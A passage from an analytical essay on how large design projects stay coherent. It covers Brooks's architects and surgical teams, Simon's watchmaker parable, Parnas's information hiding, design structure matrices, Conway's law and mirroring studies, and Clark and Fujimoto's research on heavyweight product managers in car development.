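Once the architects make a decision, hundreds of other people have to hear about it, understand it and follow it. Brooks asked how ten architects could preserve the integrity of a system that 1,000 people were building, and he answered with procedures that IBM had worked out for the System/360 hardware.

The architects' chief product is the manual. It has to leave out whatever the user does not see, because the implementers decide that. An architect must be able to show at least one way of building each feature but may not insist on it. Changes come out in dated versions on a schedule, so that implementers always know which version they are working from.

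English is not very precise for this purpose, so Brooks considered adding a formal definition in mathematical or programming notation. A formal definition is exact, and its gaps are easier to see, but it cannot explain the reasons for a rule, and readers found existing formal definitions hard to learn from. He expected future manuals to contain both formal and prose definitions, and insisted that the architects declare one of them the standard so that readers would know which to follow when the two disagreed.

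An existing machine can also serve as the definition. If the manual is unclear, an engineer runs a test on the machine and copies the result. This settles every question, but it also means that the machine's accidental behavior has to be copied. When IBM made System/360 imitate an older computer, the 1401, it had to reproduce 30 "curios", side effects of supposedly invalid instructions that programmers had come to rely on.

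Brooks recommended having the compiler enforce the definitions of interfaces between programs. The architect writes one declaration of the data two programs exchange, and each programmer includes it by reference instead of typing out a private copy. If the architect adds an item, the programmers only have to recompile. In the heating company's case, a shared declaration could have kept the sensor and the panel from using different data formats. It would not have given the two "Away" buttons the same meaning, because Brooks's method fixes the form of an interface better than its meaning.

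Implementers will have questions no matter what the manual covers, and Brooks wanted them to telephone the responsible architect instead of guessing. Each architect kept a log of questions and answers. IBM combined the logs every week and sent copies to all users and implementers, because an answer to one programmer was in effect a ruling for everybody. An independent group then tested the product against the specifications and looked for places where somebody had misunderstood a decision or never received it.

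The weekly conference and the chief architect's right to decide gave the system authority, much as Low's control board did on Apollo. The other procedures mostly preserved and spread decisions. Programmers could follow the architects' design by consulting the manual, the log or the shared declaration instead of speaking to them, so in practice Brooks relied on far more than a few agreeing minds.

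### The surgical team and its trial at the New York Times

Brooks applied the separation of architecture from implementation to the whole system. For its pieces, he adopted a proposal by Harlan Mills, a mathematician and programmer at IBM, to organise a programming team like a surgical team, in which one person operates and the others assist. The book's *Notes and References* trace the proposal to a 1971 IBM report.

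In Brooks's version, the *surgeon*, whom Mills called the chief programmer, specifies, designs, writes, tests and documents the program. A *copilot* knows all the code, discusses the design with the surgeon and can take over in an emergency, but does not make the decisions. The other eight are an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records and program versions, a toolsmith who maintains the software tools, a tester and an expert in the programming language. Two equal partners who divided the program would have to bargain over matters such as whose memory allowance a shared buffer should come out of. The surgeon and copilot do not divide the program, so neither has a separate part to defend, and the surgeon settles any difference of opinion.

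On a larger job, 200 people could form 20 such teams, and only the 20 surgeons would need to coordinate their designs. By the pair formula, that reduces the possible conversations from 19,900 to 190. But the surgeons could still produce 20 coherent pieces that don't fit together, and Brooks wrote that the whole system would also need an architect.

IBM tried Mills's idea on an information bank for the *New York Times*, which let users search an index of articles and read abstracts and full texts at a terminal. F. Terry Baker of IBM described the project in a 1972 article, which is an appendix to IBM's *Spacelab Software Development and Integration Concepts Study Report* (1973). The team produced 83,324 lines of source code in 132 person-months. Excluding the 12 person-months spent analysing requirements, and assuming 20 working days a month, that is about 35 lines a day per person, counting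 the manager and secretary. For designing, coding and testing the individual programs alone, the figure was 65 lines a day.

The quality was also high. The part that maintained the files showed no errors in its acceptance test or in more than a year of operation. Five weeks of testing on the rest revealed only small errors. The team handled six revisions of the specifications without much difficulty. Baker thought chief programmer teams could probably double normal productivity.

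These results do not isolate the effect of having one chief. The project combined the new team with three other methods. A librarian kept all the code in a library where everyone could read it. The programmers wrote the top level of each program first and added detail below it. They also used *structured programming*, which restricts the order in which a program's instructions can run to a few simple patterns. The team was also relatively experienced, and any of these factors could account for some of the improvement. Mills later wrote in *Structured Programming* that many sizable programs had run for a year or more with no errors detected, and he linked such achievements to a decade of work on programming techniques.

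Several people wrote the system. The chief programmer, the backup programmer and a systems analyst contributed 74 of the 132 person-months, and five more programmers joined for varying periods. The chief and the backup built the core, and other programmers added functions to it. Three who joined late quickly learned enough about the interface to write useful code. While the chief was away from the project entirely, the backup successfully took charge. The chief here looks more like an architect whose team had a clear central program and readable records than like Brooks's surgeon.

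The project was also much smaller than OS/360, which took about 450 times its 132 person-months (11 person-years) of work. Baker acknowledged that nobody knew whether the method would work on large projects. He suggested that one team design the system and write its core, and that other teams then develop the major parts. Brooks called the project a "single, small-scale test" with phenomenally good results. Two years after Baker's article, IBM's *Improved Programming Technologies* (1974) listed chief programmer teams among six techniques that were "still evolving" and advised managers to review them before first use.

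Stuart Shapiro, in *Splitting the Difference* (1997), reports that people questioned whether the project's circumstances were typical. He writes that the newspaper's system seems to have proved unsatisfactory in the end, and that a less ambitious one replaced it some years later. He considers the final outcome unclear because Mills presented the project as an unqualified success. If the newspaper did find the system unsatisfactory, that would not contradict Baker's figures, because a team can write code quickly and with few errors and still build something its customer does not want to keep.

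### The architect's own failing

Brooks thought a powerful architect could still be a bad one. Implementers had raised three objections to letting a small team write all the specifications: the architects would ask for too much, they would have all the creative fun, and everyone else would have to wait for them. He dismissed the last two as illusions but called the first a real danger.

Part of Brooks's remedy was to make architects ask for cost estimates early and often. If an estimate is too high, the architect can either cut the design or suggest a cheaper way to build it. The builder can reject the suggestion, and often proposes a change to the architecture that turns out to be right.

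Architects are most tempted to add embellishments when they design their second system, a pattern Brooks called the **second-system effect**. They tend to keep their first system simple because they are aware of their inexperience. They save the embellishments they think of during that work and put them all into the next system. Brooks's hardware example is IBM's 709 computer, which followed the successful 704. It had so many operations that customers regularly used only about half of them.

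OS/360 was the second operating system for most of its designers. They used 26 bytes of permanently occupied memory to handle 31 December correctly in leap years, which Brooks thought they could have left to the computer's operator. He was more concerned about features that the designers had perfected after the need for them had passed. One OS/360 program had excellent tools for planning *overlays*, which are pieces of a program that take turns in the same area of memory. But OS/360 was supposed to assign memory while programs were running, which conflicted with planning memory use in advance. Brooks would have preferred that the designers work on making that assignment fast.

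Brooks advised architects to decide, before designing a function, the most bytes of memory and microseconds of running time it was worth. This limit resembles a spacecraft's mass budget, but it also restrains the person in charge. He advised project managers to hire a senior architect who had already designed at least two systems.

The second-system effect complicates Brooks's account of OS/360. In one chapter he blames the system's flaws on letting too many people write the specifications, and in the next he blames designers who were eager to use every idea they had saved up. Both explanations may be true, but they call for different remedies. A small group of architects could have made the leap-year routine and the overlay planner consistent with the rest of the system and still wasted memory on both.

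### An aristocracy that needs no apology

Brooks knew that many programmers would resent the arrangement. He asked whether architects were a new aristocracy that told "the poor dumb implementers what to do", and answered yes and no.

Brooks argued that a system must have few architects and that somebody must control its concepts. He accepted that good new ideas about a design often come from implementers and users. If many important ideas did not fit the basic concepts, he would scrap the system and start again with better concepts.

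Brooks argued that designing an implementation is as creative as designing an architecture. The architect mainly determines how easy a product is to use, and the implementer mainly determines how much performance it gives for the money. Brooks also thought that limits help creative people, and cited Bach, who had to produce a cantata every week. In his opinion, the tight budget of the small System/360 Model 30 improved the architecture of the powerful Model 75. A Cornell University group building a PL/I compiler decided to implement the language unchanged, because debating improvements "would have taken all our effort".

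This defence of the implementers' work is persuasive, but it gives them little say over the product. It also assumes that architects know enough about implementation to see when an internal decision, such as the heating company's sensor interval, will affect users.

Others viewed the division between planning and execution less favourably. Gerald Weinberg, in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), had emphasised decision by consensus, whereas Baker and Mills, according to Shapiro, saw advantages in a more authoritarian style. The labour historian Philip Kraft argued in 1977 that managers were turning most programmers into people who simply carried out work assigned by others. Kraft was criticising how companies divided the work, and Brooks's claim about coherence could be correct even if Kraft was right about the effect on jobs.

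### One manager, two projects

Brooks's best evidence is the comparison between System/360 and OS/360. He managed both projects at IBM, and they overlapped in time. A few architects controlled the System/360 specification and the result was coherent, but OS/360 had neither that control nor a coherent result.

But the projects differed in several other ways. Unlike the software architects, the hardware architects had enough time and several simultaneous models to strengthen their position. Brooks also estimated that a programming system's external description is at least ten times as long as a computer's, so the designers of OS/360 had far more opportunities to be inconsistent. An experiment would have required two teams to specify the same operating system on the same schedule, one with ten authors and the other with 150, which no company would have paid for.

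Stretch shows that separating architecture from implementation does not guarantee a good design. Brooks, one of its architects, counts it among the method's successes, but he also uses it as an example of over-design. He quotes the computer scientist Christopher Strachey, who found it "immensely ingenious, immensely complicated" and in some way crude and wasteful. Brooks also names several large systems, including SAGE and the time-sharing system Multics, that he believes lacked conceptual integrity because too many people built them, but he gives no details.

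Brooks described the book as "essentially a personal view", and in 1995 he was struck by how few of its propositions anyone had proved or disproved. His account of the OS/360 decision has some credibility because he admits his own mistake, but he still chose the facts and supplied the explanation. He established that a large group with weak coordination produced a poor specification, but not that only one mind, or a few, could have produced a good one.

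### What the cathedral implies

Reims Cathedral, Brooks's favourite example of conceptual integrity, is a poor fit for his claim that somebody must control the concepts. Most European cathedrals mix styles because later builders wanted to improve on earlier ones, but Reims is an exception. Jean d'Orbais could not have supervised eight generations of builders, so after his death the plan survived only because others chose to follow it.

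The case is therefore compatible with the weaker claim that a coherent design should *originate* with one person or a few. Even the guidebook that Brooks quotes calls the builders' respect for the plan only one of the reasons for the building's unity. A plan was presumably not enough elsewhere, since the builders of other cathedrals also had earlier designs and departed from them.

Reims also had an advantage over OS/360 because its builders mostly succeeded one another, so each generation could look at the finished stonework and continue it. Brooks wrote that disunity in software usually comes from dividing a design among many people, not from a succession of master designers. The 150 people who wrote OS/360's specifications worked at the same time, and none of them had a finished design to follow.

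## Modular structure as a substitute for a central designer, 1962–2016

Brooks assumed that somebody has to understand a large system as a whole. Far less understanding would be necessary if the parts hardly affected one another, because each team could then do most of its work alone. Herbert Simon, who taught administration at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and studied human problem solving, made the classic case for such a structure in April 1962, while IBM was still developing System/360. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, he argued that complex systems usually consist of parts within parts, as cells form tissues and tissues form organs (Simon, 1962). He called this arrangement a hierarchy, and he applied the term even to systems in which no part has authority over another.

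### Two watchmakers

Simon explained the advantage of modular structure with a parable. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he stops to answer the telephone, he loses only his work on the subassembly he is putting together.

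Suppose each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without interruption, which has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs only ten in a row, which he manages about 90% of the time, but he has to do it 111 times per watch (100 small subassemblies, ten larger ones and the final assembly).

If *p* is the chance of an interruption at each step, a worker who starts again after every interruption needs on average

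((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1) / *p*

additions to complete an assembly of *n* parts. For Tempus this comes to about 2.32 million additions per watch. For Hora it is 10.57 additions per assembly, or about 1,174 per watch. At one addition a second, Hora finishes in 20 minutes, while Tempus needs 27 days without sleep.

Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's figure was about 4,000 because he counted only five parts per attempt for Hora. Five is the average loss when an attempt fails, but nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten parts. The correction does not weaken his argument, and he warned against taking the number seriously when applying the parable to biology.

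The rate of interruption matters much more. If it falls to 0.1%, Tempus needs about 1,720 additions and Hora 1,116, so Hora is only about 1.5 times as fast. If nobody telephones, Tempus is faster, with 1,000 additions to Hora's 1,110, because Hora must also join his subassemblies. Dividing a product into stable parts adds work, but it is worthwhile when disturbances are frequent. In a software project, a disturbance might be a new requirement, a serious error or the departure of a programmer.

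Simon's other example was a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who can only test complete combinations has to try about 50 billion billion of them on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 tries are enough. A team that can test its own part without waiting for the others gets similar feedback. But this feedback helps only if the correct setting of one dial does not depend on the others. The heating company's sensor team got such feedback when the battery reached its five-year target, but the setting was still wrong for the house.

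Simon argued that in nature, stable subassemblies can form by chance and then survive because they are stable, so evolution needs no designer. Hora, however, had already designed his watch to be built in stable pieces when the parable begins.

### Rooms and cubicles

Simon specified that this works for systems he called **nearly decomposable**, in which the interactions between subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions within them.

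His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. A coefficient *r*ᵢⱼ gives the rate at which heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j* per degree of temperature difference. It is large if they share a partition, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they do not touch. If the coefficients are arranged in a table with the cubicles listed room by room, all the large ones fall in square blocks along the diagonal.

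If temperature differences within a room halve every hour and differences between rooms halve every day, then after five hours the differences within rooms have shrunk to 3% of their original size, while those between rooms are still at 87%. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run. Over longer periods, other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures, so an observer can learn nearly everything from one thermometer per room. If a project had the same structure, the person in charge could follow it through one summary per team.

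Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, although he thought many natural ones were. He also noted an exception in the economy, where most industries interact strongly with only a few others but household consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them. Mass similarly links all the subsystems of a spacecraft, because they share a single limit.

### One index, two divisions

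Programmers in the early 1970s already divided large programs into modules, but this often failed to help. The computer scientist David Parnas observed that the systems people most often cited as problem cases were highly modularised. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), he argued that whether modules help depends on where the boundaries between them go.

His example was a program that produces a keyword index. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end, keeps every version this produces, and sorts all the versions alphabetically. "Clocks keep time" also appears as "keep time Clocks" and "time Clocks keep", so a reader can find it under any of its words.

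The first division follows the steps of the work. One module reads the titles, another works out the shifted versions, a third sorts them, a fourth prints the result, and a fifth runs the others in order. Parnas found in small experiments that most programmers would choose roughly this division. Its modules pass information through shared tables in memory, so every programmer has to know how those tables are laid out.

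For the second division, Parnas began with a list of decisions that were difficult or likely to change, and he assigned each one to a module that hides it from the rest. He called this **information hiding**. Only the line storage module depends on how the computer stores the text. Other modules call it to get, for example, the third character of the second word in line five, and it returns the character without revealing where it was stored. The shifting and sorting modules also hide when and how they do their work.

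Parnas then considered five changes that a customer or a new computer might require.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected, division by steps | Modules affected, division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | All five | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each memory word | All five | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifted versions instead of full copies | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
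| Sorting everything once, before printing | Sorting, output | Sorting |

The five changes require 16 module revisions under the first division and five under the second. The two finished programs could still be identical when they run, but the divisions differ in how much each programmer has to know, which is why Parnas defined a module as an assignment of responsibility instead of a piece of code. The second division also lets separate work begin earlier, because teams can agree on a few function names more quickly than on detailed table formats, which affect the efficiency of every module.

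The example does not prove that the method works on large systems, because a good programmer could write the whole index program in a week or two. Parnas also said that his judgement of which version was easier to understand was subjective, and he chose the list of changes himself. Hiding design decisions protects a system from changes its designer foresaw, but an unforeseen change can still affect several modules. If the customer wanted to keep the italics in titles, for example, the input module would have to read them, line storage would have to hold them, the shifting module would have to pass them on, and the output module would have to print them.

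Parnas's own specification fixed the order in which the shifting module lists its versions, which ruled out a design that produces them in alphabetical order from the start. He called this a design error that he recognised only with hindsight. His division also risked making the program slower, because the modules constantly call one another, so he proposed a tool that would merge them in the running code.

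Parnas's idea contradicted the practice on OS/360, where every programmer received the whole project workbook. In 1975 Brooks had called information hiding a recipe for disaster, because it depended on somebody defining every interface completely and precisely. In the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month* (1995), he wrote that Parnas had been right and he had been wrong, and that hiding the inside of modules was the only way to raise the level of software design. This was a large concession about how much programmers need to know of one another's work, but Brooks still believed in having an architect. Nothing in Parnas's argument contradicted that belief, since somebody had to list the decisions in the index program and set the boundaries before anyone could work separately.

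### A matrix before and after the rules

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School extended Parnas's reasoning from programs to whole products and industries in their book *Design Rules* (2000). They relied on a table called a **design structure matrix**, which lists the same design decisions down the side and across the top. An x means that the row's decision depends on the column's, so changing the column's decision may force a change to the row's.

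Here is such a matrix for six decisions on the heating controller, before the company has fixed any rules.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** Sensor: temperature chip | • | x | | | | |
| **b** Sensor: sending program | x | • | x | | x | |
| **c** Panel: reading program | | x | • | x | | |
| **d** Panel: boiler control | | | x | • | | |
| **e** App: reading program | | x | | | • | x |
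| **f** App: screens | | | | | x | • |

Every decision can affect every other. A new chip may require a different sending program, which may require a new reading program in the panel, which may alter the boiler control. The teams have to keep negotiating until no further changes are needed.

Now the company sets the message format (tenths of a degree, in a stated order) and makes every team follow it. The rule gets its own row and column, labeled R.

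| | R | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** Rule: message format | • | | | | | | |
| **a** Sensor: temperature chip | | • | x | | | | |
| **b** Sensor: sending program | x | x | • | | | | |
| **c** Panel: reading program | x | | | • | x | | |
| **d** Panel: boiler control | | | | x | • | | |
| **e** App: reading program | x | | | | | • | x |
| **f** App: screens | | | | | | x | • |

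Three marks in the rule's column have replaced the four marks that linked one team to another. A change to the chip can now affect only the sending program. Before the rule, a change to any of the six decisions could affect all six, and now it can affect two. But a change to the rule itself, in column R, may force changes in everything else.

Baldwin and Clark also argued that modules are valuable because a company can experiment with each one separately. Suppose a product has four modules, its quality is the sum of theirs, and the quality of each design attempt varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The better of two attempts at a module is on average 0.56 above the mean. A company that designs every module twice and keeps the better version of each gains 4 × 0.56, or about 2.3. If it instead designs the whole product twice and keeps the better one, the total has a standard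 deviation of √4 = 2, and the gain is 2 × 0.56, or about 1.1. Choosing module by module therefore doubles the gain for the same amount of design work, and with *n* modules it multiplies the gain by √*n*.

This calculation assumes that a system's quality is the sum of its modules' qualities and that any version of one module suits any version of another. A message format can guarantee that the panel and the app exchange data correctly, but even if each has the best "Away" button available, the two together may still confuse their owner.

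### Somebody has to write the rules

In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) describe how designers arrive at rules like R. The designers first map which decisions depend on which, and why. They then remove selected dependencies by fixing rules for the architecture, the interfaces and the tests. Colfer and Baldwin call this process "lengthy and arduous", and it requires knowledge that everyone else can do without once the rules are finished.

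Companies that made their products more modular typically began with close cooperation. Black & Decker created a range of power tools with standard components through an intense effort across several departments, and Sony designed the Walkman as a platform that it could reconfigure into many models. Colfer and Baldwin point out that a modular design rarely arises by itself inside a firm. Colleagues who can easily talk to each other tend to take shortcuts across module boundaries, and modules that are separate in theory become one interconnected system.

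Baldwin and Clark's main historical example was System/360, which they regarded as the first modular computer system. Its published interfaces eventually allowed specialised firms to enter the computer industry with their own modules. Brooks used the same machine as his example of a design that a few architects controlled. Both descriptions are accurate, because the architects wrote the rules that let separate teams, and later separate companies, work without their involvement. In a modular project, the architect does more work at the start and less afterwards, but the work still requires someone who understands the dependencies.

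### When the organisation draws the boundaries

Conway's law reflects the concern that if nobody deliberately chooses how to divide a system, the company's existing departments may determine the division. Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected his paper because he had not proved his thesis. The computing magazine *Datamation* then published it in April 1968.

Conway argued that somebody has to divide the system provisionally before designers can start, so that each group knows what to work on. That first division also largely determines who will talk to whom. Chidera (2022), in *How do committees invent?*, highlights Conway's conclusion that no organised design group is unbiased. Any way of organising the team rules out some designs, because the people who would have to talk to each other to produce them have no channel for it.

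MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, tested the law on pairs of programs that did the same job and, with one exception, were similar in size. Each pair had one program written by a scattered community of contributors and one written by a small, close team. The sample covered five product types, with two comparisons for operating systems because Solaris was much larger than any version of Linux.

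The researchers used software to find every function call from one file to another and built a design structure matrix from the results. They then traced the indirect dependencies. Their measure, **propagation cost**, is the average percentage of a program's files that a change to one file could affect. In the two heating matrices, excluding the rule itself, it falls from 100% to 33%.

| Product (scattered contributors / close team) | Scattered contributors | Close team | Ratio |
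|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance (GnuCash / MyBooks) | 7.7% | 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor (AbiWord / StarWriter) | 8.3% | 41.8% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet (Gnumeric / StarCalc) | 23.6% | 54.3% | 2.3 |
| Operating system (Linux / Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% | 3.1 |
| Operating system (another Linux version / Apple's XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Database (MySQL / Berkeley DB) | 11.3% | 43.2% | 3.8 |

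The close team's program was the more entangled one in all five product types. If the two kinds of organisation were equally likely to produce the more modular program, the chance of this result would be about 3%. The close teams had arranged their dependencies so that each one led to many others. The number of direct dependencies does not explain the gap, because it was similar in several pairs. MacCormack and colleagues add that the commercial managers they worked with almost always believed their own designs were highly modular.

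Gnumeric, which looks like an exception among the community projects, was organised like a close team, as the law would predict. One person had made almost 40% of its recorded changes, and four people had made about 70%. In the Apache web server, a community project with a propagation cost below 1%, the most active contributor had made less than 7%. Spreadsheets may also be harder to divide, since StarCalc, another spreadsheet, had the highest propagation cost among the close teams' products.

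The study cannot show why the pattern exists. Contributors who seldom meet may create fewer connections between parts of the code because they cannot discuss them. The founders of open projects may choose a modular design to attract help, and volunteers may ignore projects whose code is too tangled to understand. In the last case the design would shape the organisation, the reverse of what Conway proposed. Many of the community programs also appeared later than their rivals, so their developers could have learned from the earlier work, although Linux and Solaris date from about the same time.

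In *Influence of organizational structure on software quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili devised measures of how complicated the organisation behind each Windows Vista program file was, and used them to predict which files would be prone to failure. These predictions were more accurate and missed fewer failure-prone files than predictions based on the code's complexity, how often it changed, how thoroughly tests covered it, its dependencies or the bugs found before release. The result supports Brooks's view that organisation affects quality, but the study did not test whether the software's structure mirrored the organisation chart. It also doesn't show that complicated organisation causes failures, since managers may assign more people and departments to the parts that are already the most difficult.

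Colfer and Baldwin collected 142 studies of the *mirroring hypothesis*, the prediction that ties between people will match the dependencies between the parts they work on. Of these, 68 tested whether the match exists. Of the 50 studies of firms, 35 (70%) found a clear match, 11 a partial one and four none. The 18 studies of open collaborative projects, mostly software, gave the hypothesis much less support. Only five found a match, three a partial one and ten none. Members of these projects often worked on the same module without belonging to any fixed group.

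The other 74 studies examined whether matching improves performance, and 64 of them were about firms. Some of those 64 are counted under more than one heading.

| Finding in studies of firms | Studies |
|---|---|
| Organisation matched the design and did well | 21 |
| Organisation did not match and did poorly | 10 |
| Organisation partly matched and did well | 20 |
| Organisation did not match and did well | 13 |
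| Organisation matched and did poorly | 6 |

The first two rows support the advice to match the organisation to the design, and the last two count against it. Researchers found no partly matched firm that did poorly, which Colfer and Baldwin attribute to the researchers' habit of studying successful companies. The sample is also not random, and Baldwin helped develop the hypothesis. Still, exceptions are frequent enough to show that Conway described a strong tendency that people can overcome. Firms under separate management overcame it by building long-term relationships in which they shared technical information and had reason to keep their promises.

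### What a clean boundary leaves out

A design structure matrix records technical dependencies, so it often misses conceptual inconsistencies. The panel's "Away" button and the app's "Away" button never call each other, so an accurate matrix shows no dependency between them. Information hiding makes the problem harder to notice because neither team needs to look at the other's work. The company can prevent the clash by defining "Away" in its design rules, but only if somebody notices that both teams are about to use the same idea.

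Modularity also obstructs trade-offs between modules. Parnas's method would allow the sensor team to hide its choice of interval, since the other teams need only the message format. Hiding the interval lets the teams work independently, but it also keeps the panel team from seeing why the rooms overheat. Adding the interval to the rules would solve this problem. But if the company adds a rule for everything the owner might notice, it ends up writing something close to the complete specification that Brooks wanted from his architects.

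Modular rules help most with compatibility, because a program can check a message format. They can give a system conceptual unity only to the extent that the people who wrote them considered it.

Some products are also hard to divide into independent parts. In 1995 the product design expert Karl Ulrich distinguished **modular** products, in which each component performs one function and connects to the others through a simple interface, from **integral** products, in which components share functions or a change to one requires changes to others. In his example of a modular cargo trailer, a box keeps the rain off, a separate bed carries the load and a separate fairing reduces air resistance. An integral trailer can use one moulded shell for several of these functions. That may save weight, but a designer who alters the shell to reduce drag may also change how much it can carry. Ulrich meant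 the two types as ends of a scale, and most products lie between them.

Integral designs tend to suit goals that depend on the whole product, such as low weight or smooth operation. Bicycle gears were once modular, and a manufacturer could combine parts from several specialists. The Japanese firm Shimano then introduced a superior integrated drive train. According to the research that Colfer and Baldwin review, demand for the separate parts disappeared and the specialists left the business. A supplier of only one component could improve it but could not redesign how all the components worked together.

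### The price of a wrong division

Colfer and Baldwin use the term "premature modularisation" for a company setting its organisational boundaries before it understands the product. They found it in all ten studies of poorly performing firms whose organisation did not match the product's structure. These firms had organised themselves around modules that looked independent, then discovered dependencies nobody had recorded.

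Chrysler had an outside supplier design the windscreen wipers of the Jeep Cherokee from explicit interface specifications. The supplier misunderstood some of the specifications, the design failed, and the two companies had to start again. On the second attempt, their engineers met in person and telephoned daily. Ford tried a similar approach on a larger scale, moving the design and testing of whole modules to suppliers, and also failed. Hyundai took longer to study and resolve the dependencies, and its approach appeared to be succeeding when Colfer and Baldwin wrote.

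A way of dividing work that once suited a product can stop suiting it when the design changes. Makers of the optical equipment that prints circuits on chips organised their departments around the components of their existing machines. When a new generation connected similar components in a different way, the leading firms struggled to see the advantage because no department was responsible for the connections. Colfer and Baldwin call this the mirroring trap. In one case, reliance on working relationships from an earlier design contributed to flaws that grounded two fleets of aircraft. The whole American construction industry has the same problem. Its specialised firms match current building practice, but they cannot carry out improvements that require several trades to change at once.

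Colfer and Baldwin found that the most common remedy was to keep the division of tasks but give somebody knowledge that crosses it. Studies of complex products built by many firms found that the systems integrator, the company responsible for the final product, needed expertise in technologies it bought entirely from others. Such firms "know more than they make". This knowledge lets an integrator notice when two modules depend on each other in a way the rules do not mention, but it is expensive, and under a strict reading of information hiding it would be waste.

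## Evidence from cars and aircraft on strong project leaders, 1985–2013

Car makers have trouble drawing the clean boundaries that Parnas recommended because drivers notice qualities that no single department produces. Noise and vibration in the cabin depend on the engine, exhaust, tyres, body, suspension, seats, trim and exterior shape, which affects wind noise. The right amount depends on the kind of car, since a sports car can be louder than a luxury saloon. Nobeoka and Fujimoto use this example in *製品開発の組織能力* (2004), a Japanese paper on organisational capability in product development, to show why engineers from many fields have to adjust their designs to one another. Cars are integral products in Ulrich's sense, so they are a good place to look for the effect of a strong project leader.

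Kim Clark and Takahiro Fujimoto began a study of car development at Harvard Business School in 1985. Their book *Product Development Performance* (1991) made the study famous, but *Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) had already reported the first statistical results.

### Twenty-nine cars

The 1987 sample consisted of 29 projects at 20 companies, three of them American, eight Japanese and nine European. Each project produced an entirely new model or a major revision with more than half its parts newly designed. The cars went on sale between 1980 and 1987 at prices from $4,300 to more than $40,000.

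The researchers measured *lead time* from the start of concept work to market launch. *Engineering hours* covered the company's own work on the concept, planning and product design, but not the design of the factory process.

| Average per project | Japan | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| Lead time, months | 42.6 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Engineering hours, millions | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
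| Estimated hours with all parts new and designed in-house, millions | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.4 |

The last row adjusts for differences that made the raw comparison unfair. Japanese companies left far more design to their suppliers, whose work accounted for 52% of the estimated total, against 15% in the United States. The Japanese cars were also cheaper on average, and three of them were very small models sold mainly in Japan. After adjusting for such differences, Clark and colleagues still found a Japanese advantage of about 2.6 million hours and 12.5 months. Clark and Fujimoto (1989) likewise put the real advantage in lead time at about 12 months in *Lead Time in Automobile Product Development*.

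### Coordinators and champions

Part of the explanation seemed to be who ran the project. In a *functional* organisation, departments such as body and chassis engineering coordinate through their own managers and rules, and nobody manages the car as a whole. A *lightweight product manager* coordinates the departments but has fairly low status, works through junior liaison staff and has little influence over the car's concept. A *heavyweight product manager* ranks with the head of a major department, deals directly with the working engineers and is responsible for every aspect of the project, including the concept.

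Fujimoto's University of Tokyo lecture *Total Product Strength and Organization/Process of Development* stresses managers' behaviour more than their rank. Heavyweight managers stay with a car from concept to launch and gather their own impressions of customers instead of relying only on the marketing department's surveys. They also learn each department's "dialect" and, rather than staying neutral, start arguments when a design drifts from the concept.

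| | Functional | Lightweight | Heavyweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 6 | 19 | 4 |
| Average number of engineers (22 projects) | 1,421 | 573 | 333 |
| Hours compared with functional projects, millions | – | −2.0 | −4.6 |
| The same, also allowing for a Japanese effect, millions | – | −1.5 | −3.4 |
| Lead time compared with functional projects, months | – | −8.5 | −17.5 |

The comparisons of hours and lead time, which allow for differences between the cars, favor a powerful leader, but only four projects had one. Most of those four were Japanese, and none was American. When the researchers allowed for a general Japanese advantage, the heavyweight projects' time saving shrank to 10.5 months, with a standard error of 7.0, so it could easily be due to chance. The saving in hours was clearer, at 3.4 million with a standard error of 1.3 million.

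Even a reliable difference would not show that the leader caused it. Heavyweight managers usually led small teams in which each engineer had a broad job. In a footnote on team size, Clark and colleagues cite Brooks's argument about communication links, and projects with more engineers did take longer and use more hours. The Japanese companies also exchanged information differently. Their designers of the dies that press body panels started before the first prototype was complete and received preliminary drawings as the design developed. American companies also overlapped these stages moderately, but passed information on in large batches. Late changes accounted for 30 to 50% of the cost of American body dies, compared with 10 to 20% in Japan. Clark and colleagues attributed the difference to the whole combination of structure and process.

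Companies also did not appoint heavyweight managers at random. In a comment on the 1987 paper, the economist F. M. Scherer suspected that organisations adapt to the people they have, and asked whether American and European car makers had lacked strong individuals to promote. If so, heavyweight projects may have gone well because the companies running them had better engineers to begin with. Scherer added that the advantages of a project manager had been well known in weapons development 25 years earlier, which makes it harder to explain why some car makers had not adopted the arrangement.

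The companies chose which projects to submit and tended to choose successes, so the sample cannot show how often a heavyweight manager leads a project to failure. Case studies do not show this either, because companies rarely publicise such failures.

Close integration can also let delays spread from one group to another. Japanese projects that used more hours than expected also tended to take longer than expected, with a correlation of 0.75, while elsewhere the correlation was only 0.10. Clark and colleagues suggest that in a dedicated team with little slack, one group's delay makes extra work for everyone who has to keep up with its changes, whereas in a functional organisation the unaffected engineers can work on another car.

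### Integrity inside and out

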